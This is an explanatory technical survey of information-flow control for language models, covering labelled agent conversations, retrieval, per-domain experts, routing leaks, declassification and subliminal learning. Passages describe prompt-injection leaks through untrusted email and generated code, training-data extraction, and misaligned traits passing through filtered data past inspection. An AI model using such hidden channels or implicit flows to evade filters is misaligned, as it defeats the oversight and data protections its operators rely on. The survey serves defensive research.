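In LLMbda, each value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Sending a message adds its label to the conversation's label, and the model's response carries the resulting label. If the response is code, it runs under that label, so nothing it computes can have a lower one. To limit label creep, a program can start a temporary copy of the conversation, have the model read an untrusted email in it, extract the result, and discard the copy. The result keeps its label, but the main conversation does not acquire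 it.

The language also stops a program from changing a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Without this kind of check, a program can leak a secret as in Denning and Denning's example, where an observer learns x because the program skipped an assignment. Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, which raised a variable's label only on the branch the program took. Generated code could therefore copy a fact about a bank balance into a variable that stayed public.

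The main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code. If two starting points differ only in data the observer may not see, the theorem guarantees that their distributions of visible results are compatible, meaning that a third distribution with a total of at most 1 is at least as large as both for every result. The probabilities of a program's results can add up to less than 1 because the program may never finish.

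For example, suppose that with one secret, a program outputs "yes" with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. With another secret, it outputs "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each. These distributions are compatible because the second is at least as large as the first for both results. If a program instead outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for another, the distributions are incompatible, because a distribution at least as large as both would need a total probability of at least 1.8. If the program always finishes, compatible distributions must be identical.

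Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and the proofs describe the same interpreter code that calls the model. They also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included them. When not under attack, the agent completed 75% of the tasks using GPT-5.2. Some tasks need deliberate exceptions that mark untrusted data as trusted, and both successful attacks relied on such an exception.

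The theorem assumes very little about the model's behavior. Even if the model produces hostile code, the labels restrict what that code can do. However, the calculus represents the model as a fixed probability distribution over responses for each conversation, and uses the same distribution in both runs it compares. The model's training data therefore has no label. If a model trained on B's documents reproduces one in reply to a public question, LLMbda labels the reply public and the theorem still holds. To include training, the calculus would have to attach the weights' label to every response, and for an ordinary model that label lists every owner of the training data.

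### Keeping protected data out of the weights

The alternative is to train the weights on public data and supply protected documents only when somebody asks a question. Wutschitz and colleagues compare this approach, called retrieval, with training one global model and with training a model for each group of users. With readable(D, U) again standing for the documents that every member of U may read, the designs answer a query x as follows:

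| Design | Model that answers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | fine-tuned on all of D | x |
| One model per group | fine-tuned on readable(D, U) | x |
| Retrieval | trained on public data | x and passages from readable(D, U) |

Group models and retrieval satisfy noninterference because the dataset affects the answer only through readable(D, U). The global model doesn't have this property, so only people with access to all of D could safely use it.

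Group models become impractical as the number of users grows. With n users there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, or 1,023 for ten users and more than a million for twenty. Not every group will need a model, but changing one person's permissions can mean retraining several models. With retrieval, an administrator can change a document's label, and the new rule applies from the next query.

Retrieval also makes labels informative again, because the label of an answer based on eight passages contains at most eight documents instead of the whole dataset. Wutschitz and colleagues let someone else see an answer only if that person may read all the retrieved documents. They call a set of documents a source of an answer if the system would give the same answer from that set alone. This tests the effect of deleting all the other documents, like leaving out owner B. Forwarding the answer to someone with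 less access still reveals a little about the documents that the search did not return, because a different document that the first user may also read could have displaced one of the eight passages.

The system also has to apply the user's permissions before it searches. If it finds the ten best passages in the whole collection and then removes those the user may not read, a user who receives only seven learns that three restricted passages match the query. Any settings or word statistics that the search uses must come from data the user may read.

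### The 2023 experiments

Wutschitz and colleagues tested these designs on GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, using scientific articles as a stand-in for company documents. One collection contained 39,708 journal articles from the publisher Elsevier. The other was limited to arXiv preprints created after October 2021, because GPT-3 might have seen earlier ones in training. The researchers treated each author as a user with access to every article that author had written or co-written.

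The task was to predict an article's abstract from its opening words, as a writing assistant might. The model could draw on the main text of articles but not on their abstracts. For retrieval, a search model used the opening words to find up to 24 relevant passages, which the researchers placed in front of the prompt. The tests covered 1,926 Elsevier abstracts and 50,019 from arXiv. These are the perplexities (lower is better) when the model received the first quarter of the abstract:

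| Model and material | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-3 alone | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Global model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Retrieval from all the authors' articles | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Retrieval from the current article only | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Retrieval helped most when the model could read the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting, which resembles summarising an existing document. Predicting the abstract from other articles by the same authors is closer to writing about something new, and there the improvement was about 10% for Elsevier and 14% for arXiv. Articles by a random author made the predictions slightly worse than using no articles.

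Training separate models was expensive, so the researchers tried it for only 50 randomly chosen abstracts. For each one, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the articles that all its authors could access. On these abstracts, again with a quarter of the abstract as the prompt, the separate models scored 8.4 on Elsevier and 10.3 on arXiv. Retrieval from the same articles scored 7.8 and 8.0, and public GPT-3 scored 10.2 and 11.8.

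These results show that a system can benefit from restricted documents without mixing them into shared weights. They are weaker evidence that retrieval beats fine-tuning in general. The global model did worse on arXiv than GPT-3 with no fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning suited the task poorly. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required pairs of prompts and completions, so the researchers trained the model to predict the next sentence instead of continuous text. GPT-3 could read only 4,096 tokens at once, which limited how many passages the researchers could retrieve. Later models accept much longer prompts. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly.

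### The base model's own labels

Retrieval can enforce the labels on documents in the store, but every answer also depends on the base model's weights. Wutschitz and colleagues label these weights as public, which is reasonable for confidentiality if all the pretraining text really was public. If a crawler collected a confidential report posted by mistake, the model can repeat it to any user, and removing the report from the store doesn't change the weights.

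A public label does not resolve questions of licensing or integrity either. Books with expired licences and poisoned web pages in the pretraining data can still affect answers, no matter what an administrator removes from the store. The search model's own training data also affects which passages reach the prompt.

The union rule therefore still gives every answer the label of every pretraining source. Retrieval prevents new documents from adding to that label permanently, but it cannot separate sources that pretraining has already combined. Developers who want those sources separate have to keep them apart during training, for instance by training a separate expert on each one.

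## Separate experts for separate data sources

Tiwari and colleagues presented a design of this kind at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. Their system trains one expert on each security domain and answers each query using only the experts that the user's access policy permits. The union rule still applies to every weight, but the resulting labels are now useful because each expert carries the label of one restricted domain, along with the labels of the public base model.

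Noninterference follows from which data each step can use, so it doesn't require proving anything about what the network has learned. The data restrictions have to cover every step, because a system that trains its experts separately can still leak information when it chooses which experts to use or how much weight to give each.

### One adapter per domain

Tiwari and colleagues start with a language model pretrained on public text. They freeze its weights and insert small blocks of new weights, called adapters, into each layer. They train a separate set of adapters on each domain. Gradients from one domain's documents can change only that domain's adapters, so no weight is trained on data from two restricted domains.

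The researchers also tried retraining larger parts of the model for each domain, up to the whole model. On the five largest Reddit forums in their data, every option reduced perplexity by 30% to 70%, depending on the forum. Retraining the whole model beat the adapters by at most 0.1%, and the adapters had the fewest weights to train and store.

In the one-weight model, each owner's expert is the mean of that owner's values. A's expert is 3, B's is 6 and C's is 12. If B supplies 100 instead of 6, B's expert becomes 100 and the other two stay the same.

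Fifty domains therefore need only 50 training runs, not one for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible access policies.

### Choosing the experts

Running every accessible expert would be slow, and irrelevant experts make the answers worse, so the system selects the few that best fit the query, three by default. This step is called gating. Many mixture-of-experts models use a router for it, a small network trained on all the owners' data. Such a router carries every owner's label. Even if it activated only accessible experts, its choice among them would depend on documents the user may not read.

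Tiwari and colleagues designed three gating methods that don't need a trained router. One is used when the user names the domain of the work. It uses a table, prepared in advance, of how well each expert predicts sample text from each domain. The system checks that the user may access the named domain, takes that domain's row, removes the experts the user may not access, and ranks the rest. Each entry depends on only one domain's text and one domain's expert, so the remaining entries contain nothing from a forbidden domain.

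If the user does not name a domain, the system compares the user's text with each accessible domain. It uses BERT, a public language model from 2018, to turn a text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for similar texts. Each domain has its own vector, computed in advance from its training data. In "pairwise" gating, the system measures the similarity between the user's text and each accessible domain, then adds a bonus for domains with more data:

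score = similarity + λ × (samples in this domain / samples in all accessible domains)

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus and is 0.4 by default. The denominator counts only accessible domains. If it counted every domain, a large hidden domain would shrink all the bonuses, which could change the ranking and so reveal something about the hidden domain's size.

"Clustered" gating saves time by sorting similar domains into groups in advance. The system finds the group nearest to the user's text and ranks only the accessible domains in that group.

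### Combining their answers

Each selected expert reads the user's text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The system averages these probabilities, giving more weight to experts that predicted the text so far well:

weight of an expert = probability it gave the text so far / sum of these probabilities over the selected experts

Suppose three experts gave the text so far probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If they give the next word "merger" probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.275.

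In the one-weight model, a user cleared for A and C could receive the average of their two experts, weighted by the number of values behind each:

(2 × 3 + 1 × 12) / 3 = 6

Training on A's and C's values together would give the same result, which doesn't depend on B's value. But if the developer divided by 4, the number of values from all owners, the result would be 4.5, and the user could work out that B had supplied one value. For real networks, averaging the outputs of separate experts usually gives a different result from training one network on all their data.

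The full argument for noninterference starts with two datasets that agree on every domain in the user's access policy. Both give the same base model, accessible adapters, domain vectors and sample counts if training uses the same random draws. With pairwise gating, the system computes its answer from only these components and the query, so the answer has the same distribution for both datasets. The argument does not depend on what B's documents contain, so it covers every replacement for them.

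### Results on GPT-2 and OPT

To test the design, Tiwari and colleagues treated public data as if it were restricted. They used the 50 Reddit forums as domains for GPT-2 and 79 code repositories in five programming languages as domains for OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022. For the Reddit data, they drew 500 random access policies and measured perplexity on text from all 50 forums.

Access to one forum reduced perplexity by an average of 11.5% relative to the public model. Access to all 50 reduced it by about 38%, compared with 48% for a single model fine-tuned on everything. For code, access to all the repositories reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for joint fine-tuning.

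Users with little access gained little partly because most of the test text came from forums they could not use. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 policies on exactly the data it allowed. The 38% figure applies to a user who may read everything and could therefore safely use the jointly trained model instead. The design is most valuable to users who can access many domains but not all. For these users, experts on related subjects can partly replace a missing one. When the researchers withheld the forum that the test text came from, the largest improvement was only about 8% lower.

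With 10,000 domains, the system took at most 1.9% longer than an ordinary model and used up to 13% more memory on each graphics processor. But it needed about three times the hardware because it ran three experts in parallel on three processors. Choosing the first experts took about 0.16 seconds, roughly as long as predicting one word, though the system can make later choices while the experts run. Merging the three experts' weights into one model avoids the extra hardware but reduces the largest improvement from 38% to 29%.

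GPT-2 dates from 2019, and both models are far weaker than current ones. The argument for isolation also applies to newer models, but these percentages may differ.

### FlexOlmo: experts from owners who do not share data

Shi and colleagues applied a similar idea to a larger model in 2025. In FlexOlmo, each data owner keeps its documents, trains an expert on its own machines, and shares only the resulting weights.

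The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. They then simulated seven owners with closed collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each owner trained an expert on 50 billion tokens from its own collection.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights and a router that decides which of them process each token. The router has a row of numbers rᵢ for each expert i. If x is the list of numbers that represents the current token inside the model, then

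score of expert i = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The constant bᵢ slightly lowers the scores of the owners' experts. The experts with the highest scores process the token.

Developers usually train all the experts and the router together. Shi and colleagues instead gave each owner a model with two experts. One was the public expert, which stayed frozen along with its router row and the layers that all experts share. The other began as a copy of the public expert, and the owner trained it on their own data. The owner also trained a router row for it, starting from the average vector of a sample of the owner's documents. Every expert was therefore trained to work alongside the same public model. Experts trained without it diverged so much that they were difficult to merge.

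The developers build the final model by putting all the experts into one network and stacking their router rows. They remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and row, without further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

With all seven owners' experts, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. (The paper's abstract reports an average relative gain of 41%, but these two averages give 24%.) The researchers also built a smaller version with the public expert and three owners' experts, and compared it with ordinary mixture-of-experts models trained jointly on all the data:

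| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without optional router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with optional router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

The effect of training experts separately on performance depends on whether computation or data is limited. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than joint training with the same amount of computation, but 3.7 points lower with the same amount of data. These tests used only 100 questions per subtask, so the smaller difference could be partly due to chance.

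### Leaks through gating and routing

Both designs have a version in which closed data can still affect the choice of experts. The papers do not report these leaks, but the leaks follow from the procedures the papers describe.

Tiwari and colleagues' clustered gating groups domains using the vectors of all of them, including those a particular user may not access. The researchers partly address this by recomputing each group's centre for every query from the accessible domains only. But the groups stay fixed, so a hidden domain can still affect which accessible domains are grouped together.

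An example with domains on a line makes this visible, using plain distance in place of the similarity between vectors. A user can access domains at 0, 4 and 9, and the user's text is at 3. There is also one hidden domain. The system forms two groups with k-means, a standard method that minimises the total squared distance between the domains and the centres of their groups. (The paper does not name its clustering method, but common forms of hierarchical clustering give the same groups here.)

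| | Hidden domain at 9 | Hidden domain at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 0 and 4; 9 and hidden | 0; 4, 9 and hidden |
| Centres of the accessible domains | 2 and 9 | 0 and 6.5 |
| Centre nearest to the text at 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Experts used | those at 0 and 4 | the one at 0 |

With the hidden domain at 5.5, keeping 0 and 4 together would give a total squared distance of about 14.1, while the grouping in the table gives 13.2. The user's text and all the accessible data are the same in both columns, but different experts produce the answer. Clustered gating therefore violates the paper's definition of noninterference. But a user might learn very little from such a change, since it matters only when a text lies near the boundary between groups.

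Pairwise gating avoids the problem and was slightly more accurate in the paper's tests. It causes no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains. With a million domains, however, it took 17 seconds, compared with about 0.15 seconds for clustered gating with 1,000 groups. For systems of that size, developers could fix the group centres using public text and assign each domain to the nearest one, so that no domain affects another domain's group.

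FlexOlmo's leak is in the optional router tuning. Each owner's router row is trained against the public expert but never against the other owners' experts, so Shi and colleagues offer a way to adjust the rows after merging. For each closed collection, they train a classifier to distinguish its documents from public ones, using 250,000 of each. They use the classifier to select the public documents most similar to the closed collection, then tune all the router rows together on the documents selected for every owner.

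The tuning uses only public text, but the closed data determined which public text to use. This is an implicit flow, like those that Wahdany and colleagues exploited in data filters. The tuning also changes the rows of the public expert and the other owners. If a news publisher later withdraws, deleting its expert and its row does not undo those changes.

According to the paper, removing an expert completely removes the associated data. That is true of FlexOlmo if the developers skip the tuning, or if they restore the original rows and repeat the tuning without the publisher's selection. Skipping the tuning loses little performance, since the tuning raised the average score by only 1.1 points in both the smaller and the larger version.

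The guarantee also depends on what users can see. Some operators record which experts process each token, for debugging or safety audits, and may expose these records. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Routing Reveals Membership* that such records make it easier to tell whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data, even if the router was frozen during fine-tuning. If users can see routing records, the definition of noninterference has to count them as output.

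### Post-training is harder to separate

FlexOlmo's experts learn by continued pretraining. Developers usually also post-train a model, teaching it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, April 2026) extends the approach to post-training. Its method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model with 7 billion parameters.

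Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, prevented some of these experts from learning. A model that uses tools has to learn new special tokens for calling them, which it can't do if the layers that read and write tokens are frozen. On a test of tool use, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 with those layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. A model with no tool-use training scored 19.6. The last stage of mathematics training was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. With the shared layers frozen, the reward did not rise.

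Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert change the shared layers during part of its training. They then average the experts' versions of those layers and train a router on a 5% sample of the instruction data from all the domains. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 from repeating post-training on all the domains together and 50.5 from also repeating an earlier training stage.

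Averaging the layers and training the router jointly both break strict isolation. If an operator switches off the mathematics expert, the mathematics data still affects every answer through the averaged layers and the router. Switching experts on and off for each user therefore cannot guarantee noninterference in BAR. BAR was designed to reduce the compute needed for updates, and it does. A newer code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points while no other category fell by more than 0.5.

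BAR could still let an owner opt out. The developers would average the remaining experts' layers again and train a new router without the withdrawn domain. That domain's documents would not influence the new model unless they were also in the base model's training data or the general data that all the experts train on.

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) describes a merging method that makes removal simpler. The method computes the router using only sums over each domain's tokens, so developers can subtract one domain's sums and recompute the router. They can similarly subtract an expert from averaged weights. If three experts have values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 for a shared weight, the average is 1.3. Removing the third expert gives (3 × 1.3 − 1.6) / 2 = 1.15, the average of the other two.

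Fanì and Ersoy conclude that removal can be exact, but subtracting the stored sums is not quite enough. The method computes the sums by passing each domain's text through the averaged layers, so the remaining domains' sums still reflect the withdrawn expert. The developers would have to recompute those sums with the new average.

### Removable experts for hazardous knowledge

Some researchers use removable parts to control what a model can do, for example, to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a public release. Their methods look similar to the designs above but give a different kind of evidence.

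*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small added module for each sensitive subject, with all the modules trained in a single pretraining run. In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off had the same loss on that topic as an ordinary model after 61% of its training. For a model that had never trained on the topic, the equivalent figure was 65%.

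The two models performed similarly, so Roland and colleagues can describe their model as an approximation of one trained on filtered data. But the sensitive data was not isolated, because the method also lets it update the shared core of the network some of the time. In an experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, each batch of sensitive data had a probability of one half of updating the core, so changing the sensitive documents would still change the core.

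*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for models that have already learned hazardous material. The method adds new experts to a model and trains it so that processing hazardous texts uses and updates mainly those experts. The developers delete the new experts before release.

Jin and colleagues measure success with test scores. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, the model Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% before the procedure and 32.4% after it. Deleting the new experts lowered the score to 62.9%, and a further unlearning step on the remaining weights lowered it to 32.4%. After more fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the score rose to 42.8%. With the best conventional unlearning method, the model scored 44.1%, which rose back to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning.

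These scores matter to a developer who wants a safer public model, but they do not show that the hazardous documents have stopped influencing the model. Those documents shaped the weights during pretraining, and most of those weights remain after the deletion. A low score shows that the model answers the test questions badly. Its answers to other questions might still depend on which documents were in its pretraining data.

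A model that satisfies noninterference can still contain dangerous information. A developer could isolate a virology archive in one expert and switch that expert off for public users. If the base model had learned the same facts from public web pages, it could still output them.

### Fixed domains and duplicate documents

Separate experts allow access policies to change quickly but make the domains themselves hard to change. An administrator can immediately give a user access to another expert, and developers can add a new domain without retraining the others. But if a team loses access to half the documents in a project, developers can't split that project's expert and have to train a new one on each half. Tiwari and colleagues note that the design also allows permanent removal of data, but only a whole domain at a time.

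In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object more generally to dividing data in advance. They argue that labels for subjects such as mathematics or biology are often ambiguous and hard to obtain for pretraining data, and that fixed domains limit a model's performance. In their model, groups of experts form during joint training, and the only added rule is that the router must select experts for all tokens in a document from the same pool. For a particular subject, users can keep just a quarter of the experts and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

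However, these groups reflect subjects rather than owners. Medical documents from ten hospitals may all train the same experts, so removing those experts would remove medical skill without separating the hospitals' data. The objection to subject labels is also weaker when owners already keep their records apart. A law firm usually knows which client a file belongs to, even if it could not identify the file's subject.

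Duplicates are harder to deal with. If a news article is in both the publisher's archive and a Reddit post, removing the publisher's expert still leaves the Reddit expert, which was trained on the copy. Shi and colleagues designed their collections to be disjoint, but real owners who do not share their data cannot easily check for overlaps. Deleting duplicates across owners would also bring back the implicit flow that deduplication causes in joint training.

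Keeping the duplicates does not violate noninterference, and it is reasonable when both owners have the right to the text. But it does not help a publisher whose article someone else copied without permission. To withdraw the article completely, the publisher would have to find every domain that contains it and have the expert for each one retrained.

### Anyone who holds the weights

The guarantee applies to people who send queries through a system that enforces the access policy. An administrator or thief with a copy of all the weights can activate any expert. Deleting an expert from the operator's server does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

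This is especially relevant to FlexOlmo because data owners share their experts' weights with the people who assemble the model. Shi and colleagues tested how much training text someone could recover from those weights. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

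A public model not trained on the mathematics data reproduced 0.1% of the documents, probably because some texts continue predictably. An ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. To check the method, the researchers attacked a model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset and extracted 60% of its documents.

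The researchers expected the mathematics collection to leak more than the others because it was the smallest and its expert saw the data three times. The test used only one attack, and a better one might recover more. Even at 0.7%, about 70 of the 10,000 documents were recoverable. That may be acceptable for mathematics web pages, but probably not for medical records. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy before sharing them.

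## Declassification: deciding what may leave its label

A data owner who shares an expert's weights gives other people something that depends on documents they are not allowed to read. Noninterference forbids this, just as it forbids publishing an average of secret data. Systems that need to release such information use declassification, a deliberate, controlled exception that lets information leave its label.

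Wutschitz and colleagues define declassification as widening the set of users who may access a data item. If a model is trained on everybody's documents, offering it to people who are not cleared for all of them therefore "amounts to a declassification". It is hard to release only what the developer intends.

### What, who, where and when

*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) sorts the many definitions of safe release by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that answers only one of them can fail. For example, a shop might let its logs show at most four digits of a customer's card number. An attacker who can choose which four digits appear could request different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number.

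The same questions apply to a model trained on restricted data and then offered to everyone:

| Question | Ordinary program | Model offered to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The average of a salary list | Weights or answers that may depend on any training document |
| Who? | The owner named in the label | Usually the developer |
| Where? | One marked statement in the code | The step that publishes the weights or opens the service |
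| When? | After a payment or the end of an auction | After a review or an embargo |

Control over the release is a problem because the weights have many owners. In one family of systems that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, each piece of data is labeled with its owner, and only that owner may release it. Under the union rule, the weights carry every owner's label, so every owner would have to agree to the release.

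A rule about where information may leave typically lets it flow from secret to public only through a declassifier. For a model, the declassifier might be a review before launch. The rule fails if information also escapes by another route, such as published routing records or a list of the web pages that a private dataset helped to select.

Programming languages can already enforce rules about when information may be released. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) presents an extension to Rust that checks a program before it runs. In one example, it rejects any statement that publishes a sealed bid before the auction closes. It also handles labels that become stricter. After a payment, a shop must stop using the card number and every copy of it, but a library user who returns a book may keep the notes they took. When a licence to training data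 expires, the parties may disagree about whether the model's weights are more like a copy of the card number or the library user's notes. The checker can enforce either rule on a program's variables, but ordinary training leaves no separate variable that holds one owner's contribution.

### Why "what" is hard to state for weights

For ordinary programs, a definition called delimited release defines "what" exactly. The programmer lists the expressions that the program may reveal. If two starting states have the same public data and the same value for every listed expression, the program must produce the same public outputs from both. To publish an average salary, the programmer lists the average, and two salary lists with the same average must then produce the same public outputs.

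In the one-weight model, however, anyone who knows the other values can calculate B's value from w, so a rule that permits releasing w also permits releasing B's value. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this holds for any reversible calculation. A rule that allows a program to publish an encrypted secret may therefore also allow a program to publish the secret unencrypted, because the definition doesn't account for how hard the encryption is to reverse.

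For a language model, the simplest rule would permit the release of all the weights. It would also permit the release of everything anyone could compute from them, and nobody knows how much that is. A better attack than the one on FlexOlmo's mathematics expert might recover more documents without breaking the rule. A developer would prefer a rule such as "general medical knowledge but no patient's record". To use that rule, someone would have to write "general medical knowledge" as a calculation on the training data.

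Limiting how much information may leave, rather than which information, doesn't help much either. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, enough to hold many patient records.

Developers therefore tend to use rules that are easier to check. For example, a person can approve each release, a filter can remove forbidden content, or the developer can train a second model on the first model's outputs and release only the second.

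### Approval by a person

Wutschitz and colleagues give the example of an employee who writes an email with an assistant's help. The assistant may have retrieved documents that the recipient isn't allowed to read, so the employee can look at them before sending the email and decide whether the text is fit to share. This rule makes clear who releases the information and where. It works reasonably well because the employee can compare one short email with a few sources.

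Approving a whole model is much harder. A reviewer can read only a tiny share of its possible answers and cannot tell from the weights which documents influenced those answers. Approval also protects only against content that the reviewer can recognise.

### Filtered outputs and a second model

Suppose a developer has a teacher model trained on restricted data. The developer prompts it for harmless text, filters out anything suspicious, and trains a public student model on the rest. The student never receives the restricted data, only text that passed the filter.

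Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of rules in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April. They gave the teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, instead of a restricted document. In the main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter kept only answers made of numbers and punctuation. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these sequences and asked it for its favourite animal.

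The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students showed no such shift toward the owl when they were trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, or from teachers that preferred other animals. The numbers therefore carried the preference, an effect Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning.

They also tested a more serious trait, misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code makes it misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team had this model generate numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of the control teachers. One control teacher had been trained on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had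 explicitly requested. In another test, the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

For misalignment, the filter acts as endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, in which a system starts treating untrusted data as trusted. The numbers passed the filter, but a student trained on them still acquired the teacher's misalignment.

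### How numbers can carry a preference

In tests on several OpenAI models, the teacher reliably passed on its preference only when the student started from the same model. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because they share an initialization. Transmission between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B largely failed. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect.

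This can happen in a model with two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. The model's preference for owls is u, and its answer to a question about numbers is u + v.

1. The developer trains the teacher to like owls, which raises u to 1.
2. Asked about numbers, the teacher answers 1 + 0 = 1.
3. The student starts at u = 0 and v = 0 and learns to answer 1 to the same question. Both weights affect that answer equally, so small gradient steps raise both to 0.5.
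4. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training data contained only the number 1.

If the student had started at u = 0 and v = 1, its output would already have been 1, so training would have changed nothing and the preference would not have passed to it.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a teacher that has taken one small gradient step. If a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate that teacher on any inputs, its first small step can't point away from the teacher's step. To see why for squared error, let t be the teacher's change in weights and J the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The student's step is then proportional to JᵀJt, and its dot product with t is proportional to ‖Jt‖², which is never negative. The theorem covers only small steps, so it does not predict how strong a preference will be after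 a full training run.

Sound taint tracking would have kept the teacher's label on each number, because the teacher's weights helped compute it, and the student's weights would then have acquired the same label. Even a student with a different starting point, which might not acquire the trait, would have been labeled. The filter makes the opposite mistake by clearing data that does carry the trait.

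Inspecting the data more closely has not solved the problem. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, reports that neither language models used as classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples by hand, could reliably detect the traits. Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

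These experiments show that general tendencies can pass through a filter, but not that number sequences can carry the text of a restricted document.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each large matrix of weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

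W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets the size of that change. Nief and colleagues repeated the owl-style experiment on open-weight models with different ranks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at ranks well above or below these, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

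The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short instruction at the start of a conversation. A student trained under a prompt naming it ChatGPT chose the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. For students trained under Qwen's default prompt, switching on the adapters only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, independently found that full fine-tuning did not pass on a preference in any of three open-weight models. In their account, the instruction to love an animal works roughly like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state, and the student learns to add a similar vector. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between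 them. But when they added such vectors to teachers directly, students sometimes learned them even under full fine-tuning, although more weakly and less consistently. A student may therefore show no new preference in a test and still have learned something from its teacher.

The word "artifact" may also be too strong. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in a small image classifier that did not use LoRA, and their strongest language-model results came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether the explanation Nief and colleagues propose applies to those results. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, but all of them used LoRA. The results were uneven. In the summarisation task, for example, a preference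 for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

The results of Cloud and colleagues mean that a content filter is not a sound release rule, because it can pass data that carries a real information flow. The results of Nief and colleagues mean that the same filtered dataset may pass on a trait under some training choices and not others. A developer who trains the student in-house can use full fine-tuning or start from a different base model, which should make transmission less likely. A developer who publishes the data can't control how others train on it, so inspecting the data is not enough to decide whether the release is safe.

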